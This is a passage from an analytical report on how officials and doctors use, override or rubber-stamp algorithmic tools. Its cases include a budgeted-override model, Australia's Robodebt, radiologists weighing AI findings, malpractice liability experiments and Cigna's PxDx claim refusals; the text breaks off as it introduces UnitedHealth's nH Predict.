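The Polish clerks' behaviour suggests that each override has some drawback for the clerk, even where the rules set no limit. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this idea mathematically, using a caseworker who can make only a limited number of overrides. The limit might come from the number of housing places, her workload or her manager's patience.

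In the model, two households arrive in each of *T* periods, and the caseworker has one scarce place to give. The default policy gives it to the household in greater need. She may give it to the other household if that one would benefit more, but she can do this only *K* times in total. The gain from overriding in period *t* is *Δ*ₜ, the extra improvement that the second household would get. It is zero whenever the default is already the better choice, which happens with probability *p*. If *τ* periods and *k* overrides remain, *V*(*τ*, *k*) is the total welfare that she can expect from then on. She should override when the gain is at least

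*C*(*τ*, *k*) = *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the expected value of keeping one more override for later. A caseworker with many overrides left can use them on modest gains, while one with a single override and a long wait ahead should save it for a larger one.

In an invented example, a caseworker has two weeks and one override left. In half of all weeks, the default is right and overriding it gains nothing. In the other half, overriding is equally likely to gain 2 or 10 extra months in stable housing. An override saved for the second week is therefore worth ½ × (2 + 10)/2 = 3 months on average, so she should override in the first week if the gain is 10 months but wait if it is 2. This rule gains an average of 4.75 months, compared with 4.5 for a caseworker who overrides at the first opportunity.

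Measuring the gains in days instead of months would multiply every number by the same factor without changing her choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in general, how often an ideal caseworker overrides depends only on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. If the two possible gains were 5 and 7 months, the average and the cut-off of 3 would stay the same, but both gains would exceed the cut-off, so she should override as soon as she disagrees with the default. Waiting is useful mainly when a few cases matter far more than the rest.

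The model assumes that the caseworker knows the gain exactly, so her overrides always improve total welfare. It therefore can't be used to judge whether a real official's overrides are good, and most of the bail judges' overrides did not improve on their algorithm. The model also counts giving a place to the less needy household as an improvement whenever that household would gain more, which some housing agencies would dispute.

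Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. Because the caseworkers had no algorithm to override, the researchers inferred a default by training a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, on 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as discretionary if it differed from the tree's prediction. Some of these placements may have followed the caseworkers' usual practice in ways the tree failed to predict.

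Caseworkers departed from the default more often when places in the alternative were relatively plentiful. After a week in which more households than usual had left transitional housing, the odds that staff would divert a household from it to a shelter fell by 19 per cent. After a week in which more households than usual had left the shelters, those odds rose by 16 per cent. Both figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, about four transitional places or six shelter places. The model predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler idea that people are more flexible when they have more to give away, and Pokharel and colleagues treat the result only as a consistency check.

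They also found that, compared with Tuesday to Friday, the odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays and 24 per cent lower at weekends. If staff overrode 20 per cent of placements on an ordinary weekday, they would override about 24 per cent on a Monday. Overrides were also more common in October, when the American federal fiscal year begins, than in most later months. The odds in December were about 41 per cent lower than in October.

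A caseworker who spends a weekly or yearly budget early would produce this pattern, but ordinary office routines could too. Fewer people work at weekends, so difficult cases may wait until Monday, and families who have waited may be in worse condition than usual. The data cannot separate these explanations, and Pokharel and colleagues describe the calendar results as descriptive.

The model may still help explain the Polish figures. A clerk who believed her supervisor would tolerate only a few overrides a year had reason to save them for people with a great deal at stake. If she could get the profile she wanted by choosing a different answer in the questionnaire, she did not need an override.

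### What caseworkers want from a tool

Interviews with social workers give a more favourable picture than the Polish statistics. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, spoke to 13 people in children's services who worked with three tools at four sites in Britain and the United States. She sorted them by whether they ignored the tool, deferred to it or combined it with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Nine of the 13 combined the two. Ignoring the tool was the next most common, and deference was rare.

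One practitioner treated the tool's output like advice from an experienced colleague. Another said a high score made her review a case she had decided to close, even if she did not change her mind. A third thought that long service in social work makes people more tolerant of neglect, and that the tool counteracted this.

Practitioners' judgement still had its weaknesses when they combined it with a tool. Snow gave them a scenario in which the tool rated a boy as low risk, and told them that staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several said this would make them more cautious. Seven of the nine who combined the tool with their own judgement showed some bias of this kind. Snow accepts that the earlier case could also have been a legitimate reason to trust the tool less.

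Five conditions seemed to affect how people used the tools:

1. how well they understood the tool;
2. what they thought of human judgement;
3. whether they saw value in the tool;
4. whether they had a chance to modify it;
5. whether it matched their expectations.

The sample is very small, and staff at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in everyday work, so their answers were hypothetical. Snow also relied on self-reports and counted anyone willing to reconsider a decision. Many Polish clerks might have qualified by that standard, since they also had their own views about each case. Yet several of the conditions were missing in Poland. Clerks could not see or change the formula, and many thought it useless. Practitioners in Snow's interviews could ignore a tool they disliked, but the Polish clerks had to complete the questionnaire for every unemployed person and explain any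 disagreement, so even those who disliked the tool rarely overrode it.

Denmark's labour market agency developed an algorithm that predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) draws on a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from different public services, followed by interviews with five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and neither they nor the unemployed people could see much use for it.

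The caseworkers wanted a tool that would strengthen their arguments by giving them evidence to show people who might question their decisions. A caseworker who thought someone needed an expensive programme could use it to persuade her manager to pay, or to explain her choice to the unemployed person. The caseworkers also pointed out that colleagues, doctors and other offices contribute to a case file, although the system records the decision under one caseworker's name. An account that covers only that caseworker would leave out much of how the decision was made.

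### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. Its software compared two government databases, did some division and sent out letters. Robodebt belongs in the comparison because it shows what can happen when an agency removes its staff's judgement from a decision and leaves the rest of the process running.

The Australian agency Centrelink pays unemployment and other benefits. A recipient's entitlement depends on their earnings in each fortnight, but the figures employers send to the tax office usually cover a whole year. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government divided the yearly figure by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one. It then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported at the time.

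An invented case with simplified benefit rules shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000, and claims nothing. She then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total. People can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

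| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Correct benefit over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee, bringing the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and those who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to do so. Averaging was also unreliable for students and casual workers.

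### The checks that disappeared

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. A compliance officer looked at the file, contacted the recipient and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. An officer who saw that the woman had left her job before she claimed benefits would have closed the case. These inquiries took time, and the department managed roughly 20,000 a year.

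Under Robodebt it sent about that many notices in a week. A letter told recipients to go online and either confirm the tax office's figure or enter their earnings for each fortnight. If they did not reply, or could not find the details, the software filled the gap with the average and calculated a debt. In the early version of the system, the department demanded the money in most cases without an officer reviewing them first, and nobody asked the employer for records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found in 2017 that the first letters had not included the telephone number of the team that could help.

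In practice, this reversed the burden of proof. Australian law requires a department to prove any debt it claims, but people sent Robodebt letters had to disprove theirs with payslips that could be five or more years old, sometimes from businesses that had closed. Those who had moved house might never have seen the letter, and the department treated their silence as if it supported the calculation.

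Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but the tribunal could decide only individual debts and had no power over the averaging rule that created them. In 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled repeatedly that an average did not prove a debt and that the department could not rely on a recipient's failure to disprove it. An appeal might have produced a public and binding ruling, but the department did not bring one. It accepted the decisions in those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else.

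### Who knew and who answered

In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Days later, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging invalid in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government employee. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, then examined how the scheme had lasted so long. It was led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, and reported in July 2023.

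The commission found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention the need for new legislation. The commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not make the inquiries he should have. Morrison rejects this finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent. In 2018 an outside law firm gave officials a draft opinion that averaging had no proper legal basis, and they left it as a draft.

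Junior staff had also noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017, describing in detail how the system was raising debts without the checks that officers used to make. She knew how to correct individual cases but no longer had the authority to do so. People with that authority received her warning, but it had no effect on the scheme.

In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and another former department head, had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times in all. The serving officials received penalties such as fines and demotions, but the commissioner had no power to punish those who had left. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision in February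 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had handled the matter.

Recipients bore the errors long before any official had to explain them. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. In a 2021 judgment on a class action, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. The recipients' lawyers later reopened the case using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

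### Softening a rule for one person or for everyone

In the old system, a compliance officer who saw that a strict comparison of two databases would be unfair to one person could act on that without asking anyone to change the rule. Once the rule was in the software, correcting the same mistake meant redesigning the system. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, calls this difference an asymmetry of encoded discretion.

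Dedyaev's main example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud and that falsely accused tens of thousands of people. One administrative decision put it into use, but reversing it took nine years and a US$20 million settlement. Dedyaev argues that such systems tend to become harsher over time because an agency can count the money it recovers and report it in the next budget, while the hardship that a lenient decision prevented is hard for anyone to count. The most important design choice is therefore who bears the consequences of a mistake. In Michigan and Australia, recipients bore them. Los Angeles County, which uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, bears the expense itself if it helps someone who would have kept their home anyway.

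Dedyaev compares only six American systems, so the claim about drift needs more evidence than the claim about code. The asymmetry also made correction easier. Robodebt had made the same error for everyone, so the government could identify the affected debts and refund them in bulk.

An individual official's advantage also depends on whether she can use it in practice. Polish clerks could soften the result for anyone they met, and the software had a place to record the reason. But they usually accepted the profile, and the main correction came from the Constitutional Tribunal and the government. In Australia, it came from the courts.

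## Hospitals: doctors who read AI findings

Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from scans and X-rays, have far more freedom to disagree with software than the Polish clerks did. They train for years, they often study an image before they see an AI tool's result, and they sign the diagnosis themselves. Yet in one American hospital, only one of three departments regularly examined its tool's findings. In a large experiment, radiologists took an AI's predictions into account but were no more accurate on average.

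### From the image to the signed report

A doctor orders a scan and notes the reason, such as a month-long cough. The AI tool analyses the image and may mark a suspicious spot, give a probability of disease or fill in a measurement. The radiologist looks at the image, any earlier scans and the patient's history, compares her view with the tool's result and signs a report. The treating doctor relies on that report when choosing further tests or treatment.

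A radiologist in the United States who misses a tumour may have to answer to several parties. Colleagues may review the case, and the hospital can restrict her work. A state medical board can suspend her licence. The patient can sue for malpractice, and the court will ask whether she took the care that a reasonably competent radiologist would have taken. The tool's manufacturer answers mainly to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the company may sell it. The radiologist signs the report, but patients can also try to sue the manufacturer or the hospital.

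### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) compares three departments at a large teaching hospital. For ten months from January 2019, the researchers watched 40 radiologists there make more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool with good published results, but the tools gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own view before opening the tool's result, and the two differed in most cases.

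| Department | What the tool produced | Usual response to a conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | Circles around possible nodules (small growths) on a lung scan | Examined each mark and regularly changed the diagnosis |
| Breast | Shapes over areas of a mammogram classified as malignant | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark |
| Children's | A bone age, such as 6 years 4 months, already entered in the draft report | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their own estimate |

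A lung scan is a stack of thin cross-sections, so chest radiologists could check an AI mark by scrolling through the neighbouring slices. A white spot that continued across slices suggested a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly suggested a nodule. They also changed the contrast and looked up older scans to see whether the spot had grown. One radiologist found three AI marks on areas he had not flagged. After checking them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

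Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The checks let the radiologists test the software's result against the patient's images but did not show them how the software worked. The Dutch intelligence officers could not make an equivalent check, because the predicted burglaries had not happened yet.

In the breast department, each radiologist assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. The tool marked many harmless spots, and years of checking them had convinced most of the radiologists that it was a waste of time. They did not use the tool for reassurance either. One explained that if an area worried her, she could not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

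The pediatric radiologists estimated bone age to help doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth. They compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one picture for each year of age. The tool gave answers in years and months, and the radiologists could not tell how it reached that precision. To check an answer, they could only look at the same X-ray again. Software existed that could highlight which parts of the hand most affected the algorithm's result, but the hospital had not installed it.

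Radiologists' attitudes to AI were similar across the departments, and junior and senior staff used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other reasons for the difference: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The study covered only three departments, too few to separate these reasons. It also had no data on long-term patient outcomes, so it cannot show that the chest radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses, and quickly dismissing a tool that raises many false alarms may be good judgement.

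Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals cannot relate a tool's result to their own knowledge, their involvement is close to automation. That is true of someone who accepts results blindly, but the breast radiologists mostly ignored the results, so they were effectively deciding alone. A log showing only that a radiologist had opened the result would not show whether the radiologist accepted it blindly, ignored it, or handled it as the chest radiologists did.

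### How radiologists weigh a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists that measured accuracy, which the hospital study could not do. Most of the radiologists were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. They estimated the probability of disease from the chest X-rays of 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of any one patient so that they would forget their earlier answers.

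Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case. They counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" in the results therefore means agreement with this panel, which could be wrong.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to it but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. They therefore had relevant information that the AI lacked, and correctly combining their judgement with its prediction would have been more accurate than using either alone.

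The average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines her own view with the AI's:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds).

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. *L* is how many times more likely the AI's result is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. In a correct calculation, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and *L* counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own view. They also treated the AI's result as if it were independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

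An invented example shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25. Taken alone, the AI's result would multiply the odds by 8. If the result is based on a detail she overlooked, she should raise her estimate to 67 per cent. If it is based entirely on the shadow she has already considered, she should stay at 20 per cent.

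| What the AI's result rests on | Correct estimate | Estimate with the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|
| A detail she overlooked | 67% | 34% |
| The shadow she already considered | 20% | 34% |

She reacts too little when the AI points out a detail she overlooked, and too much when it repeats evidence she has already counted. A general instruction to trust the AI more would help with the first problem but make the second worse. The chest radiologists in the hospital study had a better approach, because they could look closely at a mark to check whether it was new evidence.

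Agarwal and colleagues calculate instead that it would usually be better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, their policy would involve a radiologist in only 51 per cent of cases, and most of those radiologists would not see the AI's prediction. The calculation includes diagnostic errors and the cost of radiologists' time, but not the loss of a doctor who could explain to a patient why nobody had ordered more tests.

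### Newer tools and trials

The experiment used CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019, and took place between January and May 2022, according to a public register entry, Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The experiment's finding that AI assistance gave no benefit on average may not apply to later tools or to other ways of working.

Early evidence on chatbots was similar. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025), which excerpts an article by Dhruv Khullar, describes a 2024 study in which doctors who used ChatGPT solved cases no better than doctors who did not, while the chatbot alone did better than both. In a follow-up, some doctors read the AI's opinion before analysing a case, and others gave it their working diagnosis and asked for a second opinion. Both groups became more accurate. This suggests that doctors can learn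 to use a chatbot well with a specific method.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse. In 93 readings the assisted diagnosis matched an incorrect AI prediction, but in 81 of these the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

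Less experienced doctors can also benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), three junior radiologists used AI to look for cleft lips and palates before birth, and performed about as well as senior colleagues. On average, they followed the AI in 9.8 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. That rate is low, but three radiologists are too few to show how junior doctors generally behave.

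The largest test, the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, randomly divided more than 100,000 women into two roughly equal groups. In one group, AI software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. In the other, two radiologists read every image without AI. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the rate of cancers found between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI detected a larger share of the cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms.

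MASAI supports Agarwal and colleagues' idea of using AI to decide which cases need more human attention, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists also saw the software's marks, so the trial does not separate the benefit of sorting cases from the benefit of seeing the marks. Together, the newer trials contradict any general claim that doctors gain nothing from AI, but they do not show that doctors now combine its results with their own knowledge correctly.

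### Doctors' reasons for using or refusing AI

Doctors say they consider more than accuracy when deciding whether to use AI. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people in four fields, six of them in medicine. One clinician said that the best doctors fit their decisions to the patient instead of relying on what statistics favour. Others worried about unexplained errors, the consequences for themselves and the effect on their workload.

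Clinicians were used to getting second opinions from colleagues, whom they could question, but many diagnostic tools gave only a single answer. Some interviewees preferred chatbots because they could ask them follow-up questions. A clinician whose hospital had introduced a secure language model said that once-sceptical colleagues were starting to try it. These are the views of a few people, several of whom had published on AI, so they cannot show how common each reason is.

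Explaining more about an AI's recommendation does not always lead to better decisions. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let doctors see how an AI model reaches a recommendation, so that they can question it and improve their own practice. However, MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research in which clinicians performed best when they saw only a prediction. Incorrect assistance did not mislead them, while non-experts trusted the AI's explanations whether they were right or wrong. Even when an explanation does not help a doctor reach the right answer, it may still help her learn from the case or justify her decision.

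Responsibility also affects when doctors consult the AI. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* reports on a study in Danish hospitals, where clinicians often made their own assessment first. The article attributes this to their need to feel in control of decisions they are responsible for. In some triage systems, by contrast, the AI in effect makes the decision and a clinician passes it on. The clinician may then have to answer for a decision she barely influenced. This role misalignment can lead to a moral crumple zone.

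One Danish radiology department encouraged its doctors to note where they disagreed with the AI and to discuss the patterns together. With such notes, colleagues can examine more than the final diagnosis, and could find that the tool often confuses scars with tumours or that one doctor dismisses correct warnings.

### Losing the ability to disagree

A doctor's authority to override an AI tool is worth little if she can no longer tell when the tool is wrong. If she stops searching images herself because the software usually finds everything, she may gradually lose the skill needed to catch its mistakes. She would then have less real discretion, even if no rule had changed and she still signed every report.

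The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

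The study could not establish that the doctors had come to depend on the highlights, though that is the obvious interpretation. It was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it earlier. Since the software is supposed to increase detection, something besides lost skill may have changed.

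Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but searched less carefully once they were used to AI assistance. A reminder or a change of routine could correct inattention, while lost skill would need retraining. Either way, patients would be worse off until the problem was fixed. A stronger study would randomly assign centres to adopt AI at different times and test the same doctors without it at regular intervals.

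In an opinion essay for *Time*, Doraiswamy and Benioff compare doctors who rely on AI to drivers who follow a navigation app and no longer know their way around. They cite research suggesting that people who rely too much on computerised aids may look less at the edges of what they are viewing. That could explain how a doctor misses a growth the software did not highlight. They also cite a survey of more than 600 people in which heavier users of AI had weaker critical-thinking skills, although the survey cannot establish whether AI use was the cause.

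Doctors in training risk never learning to read scans without AI. The junior radiologists who matched their seniors did so with AI, so their results do not show how well they would have done without it. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, senior radiologists taught trainees by reasoning aloud about images. Trainees can question that reasoning, but they learn much less when an AI tool circles part of a scan without explanation, unless someone expects them to find out whether the circle is correct.

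### Blame for a missed finding

Fear of liability can push a doctor to follow a tool even when her own judgement is better. Suppose a chest radiologist has traced a spot the tool marked through several slices and is almost sure it is a blood vessel. If she dismisses the mark and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the image on which the software circled the tumour. If she orders an unnecessary scan, the patient bears the worry, radiation and expense, but is unlikely to sue.

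Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested how jurors might react in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient when an AI tool had detected the bleed, compared with 56 per cent when the radiologist had not used AI. When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50 per cent sided with the patient, which was not reliably lower than the figure without AI. A second case, about a missed lung cancer, showed a similar pattern.

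On these figures, the same mistake was about 30 per cent more likely to count against the radiologist if she had overruled a correct warning. Agreeing with a tool that found nothing gave her little protection. Radiologists are therefore under pressure mainly to act on the tool's warnings, much as the rules in Allegheny County made it easier to investigate a family than to leave one alone.

In an earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient had been harmed after an AI gave the doctor treatment advice. They judged him more leniently if he had accepted the AI's advice to give standard care than if he had rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting its advice did not protect him in the same way.

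Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the images and deliberate together. Many malpractice claims also never reach a jury. In a real trial, a defence lawyer could explain how often the tool raises false alarms, and participants in the radiology experiment tended to be more lenient when they were given the tool's error rate. The studies measure how people assign blame, but not whether doctors change their diagnoses because of that blame.

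Agarwal and colleagues briefly considered such an effect in their data. Radiologists who were afraid to rule out disease might raise their estimates after a high AI prediction but refuse to lower them after a low one. The radiologists in the study did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. But the cases were old and no patient could sue over the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how the same doctors would act if a lawsuit were possible.

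Liability can also make doctors more careful. A chest radiologist told Lebovitz et al. that she knew of no colleague who looked less closely because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". If doctors were safe from blame whenever they followed a tool, those with too many patients would have a strong reason to stop checking its findings. A lawsuit may also be a patient's only way to make anyone explain a missed diagnosis.

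Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors might examine results more thoroughly if they had to explain why they overruled a tool. But the Polish clerks had to justify every change to a profile, which helped deter them from making any. Radiologists in the breast department also spent less than three minutes on each patient, and any explanation would have had to fit into that time. A malpractice court can ask what a radiologist did with those minutes, but it would have to question the hospital to learn why she had so few.

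## Health insurers: doctors who sign algorithm-assisted refusals

Doctors employed by American health insurers have reportedly rejected claims for tests without opening the patients' files, because software had already sorted the claims for them. Separate lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth concern whether a doctor made such decisions at all. Neither case has reached trial, so many of the best-known accusations about these tools are still unproven.

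### How an insurer decides what to pay for

Many working-age Americans get private health insurance through an employer. Most people over 65 are in Medicare, a federal programme with two branches. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly, while Medicare Advantage pays private insurers to cover the people who choose their plans.

An insurer may check a treatment before it happens (prior authorisation), during a long stay in a rehabilitation centre, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. It usually checks whether the treatment is "medically necessary" under the terms of the plan. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a nurse typically screens a claim and then a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff, reviews it. Software can do part of this work by paying claims that fit a rule, flagging those that do not, or predicting how much care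 a patient will need.

Many states require a doctor to review the claim before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, check the coverage policy and use their expertise. A bill contains codes for the diagnosis and the treatment, but not the patient's history, which might explain an unusual combination of the two.

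The medical director has authority over payment but can learn that history only from the file, while the patient's own doctor usually knows it but has no such authority. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the caseworker who had heard the call also recommended what to do.

### Cigna's list of matching codes

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list and pays automatically if they match. If they do not, the claim goes to a medical director.

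The dispute is over how doctors review algorithm-assisted refusals before signing them. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that medical directors signed refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

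In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland man with persistent bone pain. The test found the vitamin D deficiency his doctor had suspected, but a letter signed by a medical director called the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then decided he had needed the test, and Cigna paid.

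Cigna (2023) responded to the media coverage by saying that PxDx is simple software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. On its fact page, Cigna says that the process automatically approves 94 per cent of the claims it covers, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all the company's claims. Patients have already had the treatment by the time a claim is refused, and the company says most pay nothing extra. Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, reports that Cigna also says a physician reviews each mismatch individually and receives no more than 50 claims at a time.

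Cigna may well be right that PxDx involves no machine learning, but a fixed rule for matching codes is still an algorithm, and Robodebt showed how much harm simple software can do. The 94 per cent approval rate does not address the complaint, which concerns the other 6 per cent. Cigna says it reviews cases individually, which would address the complaint if true, but its former doctors give a conflicting account.

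PxDx also changed which claims Cigna refused. Cigna had often paid for cheap tests because reviewing a claim by hand could cost more than the test. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying for every such test without review. Cigna added the test after a company presentation estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

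Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended this approach to ProPublica, saying that Cigna had a right to refuse these claims and that making doctors review each one by hand would add administrative expense to medicine. Unneeded tests also raise costs for everyone and can harm patients. These are reasonable grounds for applying a rule to cheap, routine claims, but they don't justify having a doctor sign each refusal as though she had examined the claim.

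### How much time a signature needs

If a reviewer works *H* hours a day and needs *m* minutes to examine a case, the most cases she can examine in a day is

*N* = 60*H* / *m*.

ProPublica reported that one medical director refused 121,000 PxDx claims in the first two months of 2022. Over about 40 working days, that is 3,025 a day. If the director had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, each claim would have received 9.5 seconds.

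| Time needed to examine one case | Most cases in an eight-hour day | Share of 3,025 daily refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 3% |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 1% |

Even at one minute per claim, the director could have examined only about a sixth of the 3,025 claims a day. The limit of 50 claims at a time makes little difference, because a day's claims would fit in 61 batches.

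At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals would have taken Cigna's doctors 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. The company could have hired more doctors, refused fewer claims, or stopped presenting the refusals as individual medical decisions.

The calculation depends on internal figures that Cigna did not explain when ProPublica asked. It can rule out a separate examination of each patient's records, but it cannot show that the refusals were wrong. A doctor who had carefully studied the list might reasonably sign a refusal for every mismatch it produced. Her signature would then mean that she approved the rule, and a forum would need to question her about the list rather than about each of the 121,000 patients.

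Maryland's insurance regulator also answered ProPublica conditionally, writing that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with a state law requiring objective and flexible review. The regulator's comment was a response to a reporter's description, not a finding against Cigna.

### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after an illness or injury. UnitedHealth acquired the tool when it bought naviHealth, which also served Humana, another large insurer.

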